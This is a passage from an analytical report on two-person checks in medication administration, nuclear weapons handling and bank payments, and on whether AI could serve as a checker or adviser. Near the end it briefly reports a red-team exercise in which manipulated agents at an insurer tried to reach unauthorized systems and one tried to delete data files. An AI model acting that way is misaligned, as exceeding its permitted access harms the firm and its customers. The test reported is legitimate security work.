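The newer nurses did better than the experienced ones when they checked alone. They appeared to do worse with a partner, dropping from 73.0% to 67.0%. That drop could easily be chance, but the trial gives no evidence that a second check helped them.

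The trial was a simulation, and nurses who repeatedly meet planted errors may become more alert than they would be on a normal shift. According to Westbrook, the participants overwhelmingly said that independent double-checks were not feasible on a busy ward. The trial compared independent checks only with single checks, not with primed checks, so its results don't show how much a hospital would gain by making its existing double-checks independent.

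### Why two nurses catch less than the arithmetic predicts

In the trial, single nurses missed 33.7% of errors and pairs missed 22.3%, so adding a second nurse reduced missed errors by about a third. An equally good second nurse whose misses were unrelated to the first nurse's would have reduced them by two-thirds, to 11.4%.

Part of the reason is social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task when someone else shares it. The team measured this by comparing how many errors nurses caught when checking alone and when they were the first of two checkers. Newer nurses caught 73.0% of errors alone, 26% more than they caught as first checkers, which implies a rate of roughly 58% as first checkers. The second nurse then had to catch about another 15 percentage points of the errors for the pair to match one nurse checking alone.

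Westbrook puts the loss for nurses of all levels at about 10%, which would lower the share of errors each nurse catches from 66% to about 60%. Two independent checks at that rate would catch 84% of errors. This estimate assumes that second checkers ease off as much as first checkers, which the team did not measure. If the estimate is roughly right, loafing accounts for a little under half of the gap between 88.6% and 77.7%.

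The rest probably comes from errors that are hard for everyone. Suppose half of all errors are easy, with any nurse catching 93% of them, and half are hard, with any nurse catching 40%. The average nurse catches about 66% of all errors. Two nurses who never speak to each other would catch 82%, because they would find nearly all the easy errors but only 64% of the hard ones. This counts as correlation in the joint miss formula, even though neither nurse influenced the other.

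Loafing also occurs outside nursing. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes two aviation experiments in which teams of two detected no more autopilot failures than people working alone. Other researchers found that people checking an automated system in a chemical plant verified fewer of its decisions when they had a partner. In one experiment, two people together covered no more of the decisions than one person did alone.

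These results suggest that ISMP's estimate is optimistic for bedside checks. ISMP calculates that an independent double-check can cut a 10% error rate to 0.5%, based on the 95% detection rate from pharmacies. If a second nurse catches only a third of the errors the first one missed, the rate falls to about 6.7%.

Keeping the two answers separate prevents priming but not loafing, since both nurses still know they have a partner. A hospital could address loafing by recording each nurse's own result and occasionally planting a simulated error, which would show nurses when they are relying on their partner. It could also give second checkers more specific instructions, like the prompt to verify the patient's identifiers.

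### Scanners, cameras and language models

When a nurse scans the barcodes on a patient's wristband and a drug's package, the software warns if they do not match the order. *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* summarizes four systematic reviews, which suggest that scanning may reduce errors involving the wrong drug, dose, patient or route, though results vary widely between studies. *Understanding the facilitators and barriers to barcode medication administration by nursing staff* cites a reduction in errors of up to 54%. *Implementation of Medication-Related Technology and Its Impact on Pharmacy Workflow* reports that dispensing errors fell by 44%, from 63 to 35 per million, after barcodes were introduced.

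These figures describe what happened when hospitals introduced scanners, not how a scanner compares with a second nurse. Scanners at least avoid some of the problems that weaken human double-checks, since a colleague's remark can't affect the result and the scan is just as thorough when someone else is also checking. But a scanner will approve a wrong order if the package matches it, and it can't catch an error if the nurse does not use it.

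AI could extend this kind of check to steps with no barcode to scan. The University of Washington's *Wearable cameras allow AI to detect medication errors* describes a head camera that records a clinician drawing a drug from a vial into a syringe. The AI recognizes the vial and syringe by features such as size and cap color. It detected 99.6% of vial swaps and correctly passed 98.8% of draws without one.

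Even at that accuracy, false alarms could outnumber real ones. If the wrong vial turns up in 1% of draws, the camera would flag about 10 real swaps and 12 correct draws in every 1,000 draws. The results do not show whether the AI does better than a second nurse. In the simulation by Douglass and colleagues, all 21 pairs who double-checked caught the wrong vial, but with so few pairs, the true rate could be as low as about 87%.

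A cheaper device could suit hospitals that are short of staff. *Low-cost head-mounted camera system for medication-error detection* (Nsumba, Kaitesi and colleagues, 2026) describes a head camera that uses about $100 of parts, runs without a network and sounds a buzzer when it detects a mismatch. Clinicians in a Ugandan hospital wore it comfortably through eight surgical sessions. The pilot did not measure how many errors the device caught.

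A much larger study followed the routine use of AI in eye surgery. *Large-scale observational study of AI-based patient and surgical material verification system* (Tabuchi, Ishitobi and colleagues, 2024) compared about 18,800 operations before a Japanese hospital added AI to its surgical checklist with about 18,800 after. The AI verified the patient's face, the eye due for surgery and the replacement lens. Staff kept all their existing checks, so the study tested AI as an additional check.

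The AI caught 30 mistakes before they reached a patient, whereas staff had reported nine in the earlier period. Some of that increase may be because software logs incidents more reliably than people report them. Five errors reached patients after the change, compared with one before, a difference that chance could explain. In four of the five, staff had not used the AI check. Two of those four involved lens types that the AI had not yet learned to recognize.

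In the fifth case, four members of staff did the usual check before a procedure and did not notice that the surgical drape exposed the wrong eye. The AI repeatedly flagged the mistake, but the nurse could not get the warning across to the surgeon, even after eight attempts. Neither the AI nor the nurse could stop the surgeon, who injected anesthetic into the wrong eye. The patient had no lasting harm.

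Language models can check an earlier stage, the doctor's order. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* tested this on 91 prescribing errors in 16 medical specialties, comparing a language model alone, a pharmacist alone and a pharmacist using the model. The pharmacist using the model did best and was 1.5 times as accurate as the pharmacist alone on errors that could cause serious harm. But this combination still missed 39% of the errors, and 43% of its warnings were wrong. The study did test a model working without a person, but that model would replace a pharmacist reviewing orders.

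Most of the other recent work also concerns pharmacists. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, tested a model as an aid to pharmacists. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* tested AI help for pharmacists comparing pills with the prescribed drug. Huang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, tested five models on their own, using questions from a pharmacists' competition. None of these AI studies replaced the second nurse with a machine.

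### Where a second nurse is worth the time

Software that required a second signature would have changed little at the Sydney hospital, where nurses already did some kind of double-check for more than nine in ten of the doses that needed one. The software would also have to keep the two nurses' answers separate. The randomized trial gives some support for separate checks when two experienced nurses prepare a drug that could kill, but little for using them with every drug on a ward or expecting them to make up for a new nurse's lack of skill at checking alone.

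Double-checks of controlled drugs, such as opioids, are also meant to prevent diversion, in which staff take the drugs for themselves or to sell. Halligan and colleagues examined the policies of 82 English hospital trusts, and all of them required double-checks for at least some controlled drugs. A primed check can still prevent diversion, because the second nurse is a witness even if they don't recalculate the dose. The studies described here counted errors, not thefts, so they are no reason to stop requiring a second nurse for controlled drugs.

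The optional checks in Sydney are encouraging for AI advisers because they suggest that a second check helps more when someone has a reason to ask for it. In Sydney that reason came from the nurse, and an AI's recommendation may not focus a colleague's attention in the same way. The simulation with the checklist suggests wording the advice as a task, such as "Compare the wristband with the order", because a statement like "the patient's identity looks correct" gives the second nurse a reason to skip the comparison.

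The medication studies give only indirect support for keeping AI out of the check. Primed checks on real wards showed no clear benefit, and independent checks in a simulation showed a modest benefit, but the two studies differed in much more than priming. Experiments on automation bias test the effect of AI advice more directly.

An AI that replaced the second nurse would have to meet a fairly low standard, catching more than about a third of the errors that the first nurse missed, or about half if the nurses were experienced. The camera's 99.6% does not show that it would meet this standard even for vial swaps, because the swaps that get past a nurse may also be the hardest for a camera to recognize. A hospital would need to test the AI on errors that its own nurses had missed, and on every kind of error that the second nurse was there to catch, since even a camera that recognizes vials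 perfectly would not have caught the infusion rate error at the Canadian cancer center.

*Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026) sets out a feasibility study in English hospitals. Six wards or services will stop routine double-checks by a second nurse and remove the second electronic signature. A careful single check will become the default. Newly qualified and temporary staff can ask a colleague about one difficult point, such as a complex calculation, instead of repeating the whole check together. Cancer wards are excluded.

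The study is too small to show whether errors increase, and is meant to prepare for a randomized trial. Before that trial can start, the researchers have to set a non-inferiority margin, the largest increase in errors they would still count as no worse than double-checking. A hospital that wanted to replace the second nurse with an AI would also have to decide how many extra errors, if any, it would accept to save nurses' time.

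## Nuclear practice and the lone insider

Nuclear weapons handling is a better test than hospital studies of a rule meant to stop deliberate harm, because its procedures are designed for the possibility that any single worker might tamper with a weapon. Hospital studies count mistakes, so they are little help in judging such a rule.

Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) reports that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a trusted longtime employee, stole 1.5 kg of weapons-usable uranium from a Russian plant. The Nautilus Institute's *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials* (2017) describes sabotage at Doel-4, a Belgian power reactor, where an insider drained the turbine's lubricant in 2014. The reactor was shut for months, and three years later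 nobody had identified the culprit.

### Who may form a team

The US Air Force calls its rule the two-person concept. Its *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) aimed to ensure that a lone individual "cannot perform" an incorrect or unauthorized act on a weapon. The 2020 instruction that replaced it aims only to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act, which is a more realistic goal for two people watching each other.

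A team has at least two members, and their commander must authorize each of them. Members must pass reliability screening, complete nuclear safety training, know the task's safety requirements and be able to detect a wrong act promptly. Once they begin, they must keep watch until authorized people relieve them or they have secured the weapon.

Two-person teams work in no-lone zones, areas that nobody may enter alone. Signs mark these zones on the inside but never on the outside, presumably because outside signs would show a thief where to go. A violation occurs whenever one person has had the chance to tamper with a weapon, even if nothing is out of place. By that standard, leaving a nurse alone for a minute with an open opioid cabinet would count as a violation.

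The Air Force also restricts who can work with whom. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team, and the guard who controls entry to a zone may not team up with someone inside it. People cleared for Sigma 14 information, which concerns ways to set off a weapon without authorization, may not join a team with access to a weapon. During some maintenance at missile sites, two combination locks secure a door, and no team member may know both combinations.

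At Delta One, a Cold War missile launch center in South Dakota, the layout of the room enforced the two-person rule. The National Park Service's *EWO Countdown* explains that two officers had to turn their keys in unison, at switches 12 feet apart. A launch also needed a second "vote" from another launch center or an airborne command post, so two officers conspiring in the same room could not launch on their own.

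### Which requirements an AI could meet

An AI could meet some of these requirements better than others:

| Requirement | What an AI could do | Where it would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability screening | Pass thousands of tests | The results would hold only for that version, in situations like those tested |
| Knowledge of the task | Recall every step of the procedure | It might not recognize a fault that the procedure does not mention |
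| Position to detect a wrong act | Watch from several angles at once | An insider could block a camera or alter its feed |
| Power to stop the act | Lock a door, cut the power or sound an alarm | It could not pull someone's hand away |
| Nobody alone with a weapon | Count the people in a zone | It would not be a second person |

Detection is the easiest task for an AI, and simpler machines already do some of it. When no team is present, the Air Force may keep critical weapon components in a locked vault with motion detectors. The detectors must report independently to a remote post that is always staffed, and the alarm circuit must detect any tampering with it. A camera system that raised an alarm when it detected only one person in a no-lone zone would fit well with these safeguards, and it would enforce the two-person rule without serving as a team member.

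Reliability is much harder. Screening people is far from perfect. Bunn and Sagan give the example of Sharif Mobley, who worked at five US nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008 and was later arrested in Yemen for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. Mobley had told fellow union members, "if a holy war comes, look out," and apparently none of them reported it. Pairing people limits the damage from such failures, because both people would have to be unreliable at the same time. But if one AI model served as the second member of every team, an insider who learned how to mislead it in one vault could mislead it in every vault.

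Putting the keys far apart does not restrain software, which can send commands from two places at once. An AI would need to be under separate control, as any AI approver would. It could also undermine the rule that no one may know both lock combinations, because if it assisted everyone on a maintenance team, it might end up storing both.

The Air Force's rule for visitors may suit AI better. A person who does not qualify for a team may enter a no-lone zone to do a specific task if a two-person team escorts them and can recognize a wrong act. Two technicians could use an AI diagnostic tool on the same terms, provided they understood its work well enough to notice errors.

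Existing rules limit what ordinary software may do near a nuclear weapon. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive Safety Manual* (2009) forbids test equipment that connects to a weapon's circuits from relying on software alone to keep the weapon in a safe state, and it requires a separate means of verification.

The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) requires an authorized person to initiate every critical signal, such as one to arm or launch a weapon. The software may send the final, irreversible signal only after two distinct human confirmations that nobody could give by accident, although the same person may give both. Canceling takes a single action. An AI could fit this pattern if it could cancel but not confirm. Fooling the AI would then let an insider stop an authorized launch but not start an unauthorized one.

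Some memory chips move data around to spread wear. Where this could affect a critical signal, the manual also allows it only if developers test every possible combination of addresses. A language model could not meet that standard, because nobody can test one on every possible input. The Air Force was rewriting the manual in June 2025, according to the Air Force Safety Center's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025), so some details may have changed.

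### Checking each step as it happens

In nuclear work, peer checking means a colleague confirms a step before or while someone carries it out. In independent verification, a second person checks the result separately afterward. When a weapon's explosives are exposed, the Department of Energy requires something close to peer checking. Nobody may come within about six feet alone. Someone reads a step of the procedure aloud, the workers perform it, and someone records that it is complete. Both members of the team must watch every operation, and each is responsible for its safety.

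One of the two workers may read the steps aloud only if both can step away from the weapon during the reading. Otherwise a third person reads them. An AI could probably take over the reading more easily than any other job in the procedure, although the manual requires a person. If the AI misread a step, both workers would hear the same wrong instruction, so they would still need the printed text in front of them.

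Hearing the step first primes both people. A blind check afterward would catch some errors that priming hides, but it could come too late if the wrong step set off the explosives. The manual's procedure makes the check less independent but leaves a chance to stop the act.

The Air Force adds a separate check when maintenance crews seal certain doors at missile sites. The crews confirm the seal's serial number with someone off-site, both when they attach it and when they break it. They receive new seals each day and may not store spares on-site, which makes it harder for an insider to replace a broken seal unnoticed. These precautions are sensible because seals can be defeated quickly. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of 120 types of seal in which testers defeated every one, taking about five minutes on average.

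### Sagan's warning and Bunn's reply

Adding more people than a two-person rule requires may not improve security. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the sites less secure.

*With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) summarizes the three reasons, one of which is common-cause failure. Norman's example is a DC-10 airliner whose three hydraulic lines ran through the same part of the fuselage, so one accident destroyed them all. A single traitor among guards can have the same effect, and a larger force is more likely to include one. If each guard has a 1% chance of being disloyal, independently of the others, two guards have about a 2% chance of including at least one traitor, and 20 guards have about an 18% chance.

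Another reason is shirking, Sagan's term for social loafing. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. The third reason is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected, as when drivers wearing seat belts go faster. Norman adds that the most dedicated workers will bypass security that gets in the way of their work, for instance by propping open a locked door.

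Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect one another but questioned how much. Sagan's shirking model starts with one guard who is 75% effective and takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness for each one added. If each of n guards stops an attack with probability e, and they succeed or fail independently, the whole force stops it with probability:

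1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

Bunn tried gentler assumptions, in which each added guard leaves the others with 85% or 95% of their previous effectiveness. The formula gives very different results:

| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each keeps 85% | Each keeps 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

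A second guard helps in all three versions, but the value of a third depends entirely on which version is right. Bunn pointed out that no public data settled this, and recommended using mock attacks to find out. More guards might even make each one more effective, since some guards at US power plants said they would probably run from attackers who outgunned them.

Bunn also argued that a larger force has enough people for a two-person rule, whereas a small one may not. This is a good answer to the worry about traitors. The 18% matters if one disloyal guard can do the damage alone. If the damage takes two, the chance that both members of a randomly chosen pair are disloyal is only 0.01%. Conspirators recruit each other, so the true figure would be higher. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which about 10% of the crimes involved several insiders.

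In *How a System Backfires* (2008), Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Common-cause failure could make adding guards backfire. Shirking wasted effort and made common-cause failure worse. Overcompensation did not make the system backfire. These results depend on assumptions about behavior, and Sagan said in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017) that his exchange with Bunn had shown them both that good empirical work on insiders was lacking.

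The argument also applies to adding an AI as a third check. In Sagan's model, two guards each stop 60% of attacks and together stop 84%. If adding an AI made them relax as much as adding a third guard would, each would stop 45% and the pair about 70%. The AI would then have to stop 47% of the attacks they missed to bring the total back to 84%. Nobody knows whether people would relax that much, but an organization could measure it before counting the AI as extra protection.

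### The missiles nobody checked

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 bomber left Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota for Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, carrying six nuclear weapons that its crew believed were unarmed cruise missiles. The Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force failure to maintain nuclear weapons accountability* says the mistake went unnoticed for 36 hours. A U.S. Air Force investigation confirmed that Minot's bomb wing had permitted an unauthorized transfer.

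Four groups should have checked the missiles before takeoff, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. The last person who could have caught the error before takeoff was an officer in the bomber's crew, who inspected only one of the two missile pylons, the one with the correct, unarmed missiles. The missiles then sat at Barksdale for nine hours until the crew who came to unload them followed the procedure and found the warheads.

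The Defense Science Board (2007), which advises the Pentagon, examined the systemic causes, found that the groups had not followed the procedures for checking the missiles, and made 16 recommendations. The Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management, which the defense secretary appointed in 2008, reported that investigations of this incident and another had found a serious decline in focus, expertise and discipline in the Air Force's nuclear work.

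Those findings support Sagan's point about common causes. If each of the four groups had independently missed 10% of such errors, all four would have missed the same error only once in 10,000. A decline in discipline that weakened every check is a much better explanation than bad luck. Shirking may have contributed, because each group could expect another to look, but people also skip checks when they are rushed or badly trained. The findings also give Bunn some support, because the crew who found the warheads were one more check.

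The mistake at Minot was unintentional, but it exposed a gap that an insider could use to steal a weapon. People apply the two-person concept to things they believe are nuclear weapons, and everyone believed these missiles were unarmed. An AI that compared each missile's serial number with the warhead inventory might have caught the error, if someone had scanned the missiles and the inventory was correct.

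More alarms do not necessarily improve security. Bunn and Sagan describe how an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee in 2012. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras for checking them had been broken for months. Guards inside the building heard the protesters hammering on the wall before dawn and assumed it was construction work. Guards could similarly learn to ignore an AI camera that often miscounted the people in a no-lone zone.

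### One person decides

The two-person concept covers the handling of nuclear weapons and the execution of orders, but not the decision to use the weapons. In the United States, the president alone makes that decision, and no law requires anyone else to agree. Officers check that an order comes from the president, but they have no authority to reject it as unwise.

The Air Force's safety standards reflect this division. They call for measures to prevent a deliberate launch unless war orders or a competent authority direct it. For safety design, the weapon system treats targeting data received through national command channels as valid. The two keys can therefore stop a rogue launch officer, but they don't protect against a president who acts on bad information.

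In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In October 2024 President Biden signed a memorandum requiring human oversight, safety testing and other safeguards for many military uses of AI. These safeguards cover uses ranging from intelligence reports to nuclear strikes, according to Breaking Defense (2024). That November, Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

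None of these commitments specifies what AI may tell the people who decide. The 2022 review comes closest because it mentions informing the president, but an analyst who reads an AI summary and passes it on counts as a human in the loop. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that US officials want AI to speed up decisions, help orders arrive securely and process intelligence. They say a machine alone will never decide to use nuclear weapons, but that humans need to be in "or at least on the loop". A person on the loop supervises a system that can act without waiting for approval.

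### Whether AI should advise the president

The main argument for AI advice is that it could save time. A long-range missile can arrive in about half an hour, which leaves a president only minutes to decide. An AI could compare satellite and radar reports much faster than a person and point out where they conflict. When a warning comes in, it might also find an innocent explanation that frightened staff had overlooked. If it saved five minutes of analysis, the president could use them to question advisers or wait for better evidence.

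But the president might be expected to decide five minutes sooner. The AI would also be very hard to test, because there are no records of real nuclear missile attacks. Even a very accurate system could raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it assesses one ambiguous signal a day and mistakes one in 1,000 for an attack. If a real attack came once a century and the system always detected it, there would be more than 36 false alarms for each real one. A president who saw only "99.9% accurate" on a screen could easily conclude that an alarm was almost certainly real.

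The president's advisers may also agree only because they have all read the same AI summary. Shanahan's proposal that staff disclose any use of generative AI would help, but the president would also need at least one adviser who had worked from the original sensor reports.

The strongest reason for caution is that a lone insider who could not reach both launch keys might still be able to change an AI's data or instructions from an office far from any weapon. Banning AI advice would close that route, but it would also give up a tool that might expose a false warning. A narrower use is easier to defend, in which AI points out conflicts between sensors and gives reasons for doubt but never serves as confirmation that an attack is real. An insider could still use it to cast doubt on a genuine warning, so any change to the model, its instructions or its data sources should require two people,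 just as work on the weapons does.

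## Banking practice, where both approvals pass through software

At the Delta One launch center, the two officers' switches were 12 feet apart, but the two approvals for a bank payment are usually entries in the same computer system. One confusing screen can therefore mislead both people, and an intruder may be able to supply both approvals. Banks routinely enforce maker-checker in software, so they are a good place to see whether two enforced approvals amount to two judgments. Most of the public evidence comes from payments that went wrong, so it shows how the checks fail but can't be used to estimate how often.

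### How a large payment goes out

Suppose a manufacturer asks its bank to pay $40 million to a supplier abroad. An employee in the bank's payments department, called the maker, enters the amount, currency, date and account number from the customer's instruction. The software checks that the account number has a valid format and that the manufacturer has enough money, but it can't check whether the manufacturer owes anyone $40 million.

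The software then applies the bank's limits. Each employee has a maximum amount they may enter or release, and the customer may have a daily limit. A small payment might need one release, while a $40 million payment might also need a senior manager to release it.

Next, the checker opens the payment from a separate user account, because the software blocks the maker from releasing it. If the screen shows the maker's entries above a button marked "release", the checker is primed to approve them. Some payment software requires the checker to retype the amount, currency and date, and holds the payment if the entries differ. Retyping is very good at catching mistyped digits, but it can't catch a forged instruction because both employees copy the same forgery.

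The call-back checks for forged instructions. Before the bank releases the payment, someone phones the manufacturer on a number the bank already holds, never one from the instruction, and asks for the amount and account. Someone other than the maker should call, because a dishonest maker could record a call that never took place. Unlike the earlier steps, a call-back brings in information from outside the bank's software.

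Reconciliation comes last. Staff who neither entered nor released the payment compare the bank's records with statements from the other banks involved, and investigate anything that doesn't match. By then the $40 million has left the bank, but the bank may still get it back if it asks quickly.

### Citibank and the Revlon lenders

On August 11, 2020, Citibank meant to send $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Instead, it wired them about $894 million of its own money, according to midpage's *In re Citibank* (2022), a summary of the later appeal. In effect, it repaid Revlon's loan three years early.

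In his 2021 trial court findings, Judge Jesse Furman explained how three people approved this. The interest payment was part of a complicated refinancing, and Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, could handle it only if staff entered it as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan. To keep the principal in the bank, they then had to direct it to an internal account by filling in three fields, named "principal", "front" and "fund". The maker, who worked for a contractor in India, filled in only "principal". A checker at the same contractor thought that was enough, and so did the Citibank manager in Delaware who gave the final approval. Flexcube displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but it didn't give the amount, and everyone expected some money to leave.

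The enforcement worked as designed. Three authorized people each looked at the transaction and sincerely approved it. They shared a false belief about what the software would do, so a fourth approver with the same training might well have agreed.

Citibank found the error the next day, asked for the money back, and recovered about $385 million. Other lenders refused to return roughly $500 million, and the trial court let them keep it. Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) points out that Citibank would have borne the loss if the ruling had stood. The appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022.

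We can only infer what an AI would have changed. An AI that only enforced the approvals would have made no difference, since Citibank already had three. A stricter check could have required the manager to type the total that should leave the bank, then compared it with the outgoing wires. The manager's entry of $7.8 million would not have matched the $894 million in wires, so ordinary code could have stopped the payment without AI.

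An AI adviser could probably have prevented the error too, if it had read the outgoing wires as well as the entry screen. An adviser that saw only the screen might have misread the three fields just as the staff did. The approvers all made the same mistake without any AI advice, so a bank can't assume that its people are independent just because no AI has advised them.

### Bangladesh Bank and the borrowed identities

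In February 2016, intruders inside the network of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 orders to pay out a total of about $951 million from the central bank's account there. The orders went over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments, and looked genuine.

The New York Fed carried out five of the orders, worth $101 million. $20 million went to Sri Lanka and was returned after a bank handling the transfer queried a misspelling of "foundation" in the recipient's name. The other $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines, and most of it vanished through casinos. Reuters later reported that luck had helped to stop the remaining orders, because the Philippine branch's address contained "Jupiter", also the name of a shipping company under US sanctions. In 2018 the US Justice Department charged a North Korean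 programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over this theft and other attacks.

The thieves got past Bangladesh Bank's approval steps by completing them themselves, so the software recorded valid approvals that no authorized person had given. In a May 2016 notice to customers, SWIFT said that attackers in such cases obtained the credentials of operators with authority to create, approve and submit messages, then impersonated them. SWIFT did not specify whether a single stolen login carried all these powers or the thieves combined several.

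This exposes a gap in the rule that software should count people instead of accounts. If an intruder uses two stolen logins, the software looks up the owners of the two accounts, finds two different people and lets the payment through. The bank also has to check that each owner is present, for example by requiring a physical security key that a remote intruder can't copy.

The thieves also interfered with reconciliation. BAE Systems, a British defense and security company, analyzed malware that it linked to the theft. The malware could delete records of the fraudulent orders from the SWIFT software's database and intercept the confirmations the bank normally printed. When the printer stopped working, staff assumed it was an ordinary fault. The thieves had struck just before a weekend, so the New York Fed's questions went unanswered.

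An AI enforcing the rule on the same network would probably not have helped, because the intruders could have satisfied the rule or tampered with the AI, as they did with the SWIFT software. A lock on separate equipment that required two physical keys would probably have stopped them, as would a call-back if the New York Fed had refused to pay until someone in Dhaka answered the phone.

An AI adviser would also have been most useful outside Bangladesh Bank. At the New York Fed, it could have pointed out that a central bank was suddenly sending millions of dollars to private individuals, and someone could have held the orders. At Bangladesh Bank, the malware might have fed it false records. Keeping AI out of the check would have made no difference, because that is meant to protect the approvers' judgment, and the thieves had bypassed the approvers.

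British financial firms can now rehearse a modern version of this attack, in which an attacker uses AI agents to get around a firm's controls, creates staff accounts and uses them for theft and fraud. An industry and government group added the scenario to a shared library in 2026, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Because an attacker who can create staff accounts doesn't need to steal anyone's password, creating an account that can release payments should also require two people.

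### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion when it meant to credit $280. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the payments had become stuck after a sanctions check and that staff had to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen was prefilled with 15 zeros. The employee entering the payment was supposed to delete them but didn't, and a second employee who checked the transaction also missed them.

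A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit appeared, and Citi reversed the credit within hours. No money left the bank. Citi said its controls had quickly identified the error and that others would have stopped the money from leaving. Citi had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024, down from 13 the year before, according to an internal report cited by the newspaper.

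The sum was roughly three-quarters of the world's annual economic output, and the checker's job was to look at it. The most likely explanation is that the checker did not really read the amount, or read the digits without taking in its size. The employee who later caught the error was looking at balances, where a missing $81 trillion is hard to overlook, rather than rechecking the same form.

Catching the error after ninety minutes was soon enough because both accounts were inside Citi. The Revlon payment went to outside lenders, so when Citi found the error a day later, it faced two years of litigation. Reconciliation therefore protects internal transfers well, but it is a weak substitute for a good check before money leaves the bank.

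Again by inference, an AI that enforced two approvals would have let the credit through, because two employees had handled it. A fixed limit would have blocked it, even one set as high as Citi's total assets of about $2.4 trillion. An AI adviser would almost certainly have noticed the amount, though displaying it in words might have worked as well. Without AI, the result would have been what actually happened, when the first check failed and a later one succeeded.

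### Whether an agent can be maker or checker

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulators internationally. In the June 2026 draft of its sound practices, it listed controls for AI agents that carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' money. One is "human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value". Another blocks agents from direct access to payment systems, so a person has to carry out the payment. The FSB also recommended giving each agent its own identifier and keeping a record of its transactions.

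The word "or" in the first of these controls allows for different arrangements. A bank that replaces its maker with an agent and keeps its human checker still has human approval, but only one person now judges each payment instead of two. The FSB also did not say that both authorizers under dual authorization must be people. It didn't discuss particular combinations, so the last column of this table is an interpretation.

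| Who enters the payment | Who releases it | People who judge it | Fit with the draft, above the set value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Another employee | Two | Ordinary maker-checker, with no agent involved |
| Agent | Two employees | Two | Fits any reading |
| Agent | Employee | One | Fits, as human approval |
| Employee | Agent | One | Unclear, because the employee proposed the payment |
| Agent | Another agent | None | Fits only if two systems can give dual authorization, and a person may still have to carry out the payment |

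An agent could also split payments to stay below the approval threshold, as an embezzler can, but much faster. If the threshold is $10,000, a faulty or hijacked agent could send 500 payments of $9,900, almost $5 million in total, without needing anyone's approval. The bank therefore also needs to limit the total the agent can send.

The FSB published its final guidance on October 15, 2026. It called for closer human oversight of riskier uses and asked firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). Such a trigger could cover a small payment to a new account as well as a large one to a familiar supplier. The practices are voluntary, and large institutions may need stronger safeguards than small ones. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in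 Financial Services* (2026) also describes a case from the final report in which testers at a large life insurer manipulated agents into trying to access unauthorized systems. One agent tried to delete data files. An insider could try to manipulate an agent that enters payments in the same way.

The FSB's draft suggested adapting personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". JPMorgan Chase objected in its response to the consultation. The bank wanted firms to focus on being able to trace an agent's actions, including which person, software service or other agent had invoked, approved, configured or supervised it. In the final version, the FSB dropped the idea and instead warned that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

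This matters for maker-checker because a bank that regarded an agent as an employee could more easily let it act as one of the two employees. The change weakens the case for doing that but doesn't forbid it. JPMorgan's list would also help a bank check that two approvals are under separate control, for example by showing whether the person who released a payment had configured the agent that entered it.

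Another respondent, Design Pty, complained that the FSB's draft treated human approval as a control without addressing how a firm creates, records and later verifies an approval. The theft from Bangladesh Bank supports this criticism, because the bank's software could show that the right accounts had approved the orders but not whether the right people were using those accounts.

National supervisors have mostly addressed the question indirectly. Singapore's central bank does not plan to consult on further guidance for agents until 2027. In an August 2024 circular, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks to keep a person in control of decisions during the early stages of using generative AI with customers. The circular was about protecting customers from inaccurate or misleading output, not about who releases a payment.

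Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB considered overall accountability more important than having a human in the loop. This view makes some sense for honest mistakes, since a named executive has a reason to replace a human check that doesn't work. It is less reassuring about insiders, because a second approver might prevent a theft that an accountable executive would otherwise have to answer for afterward.

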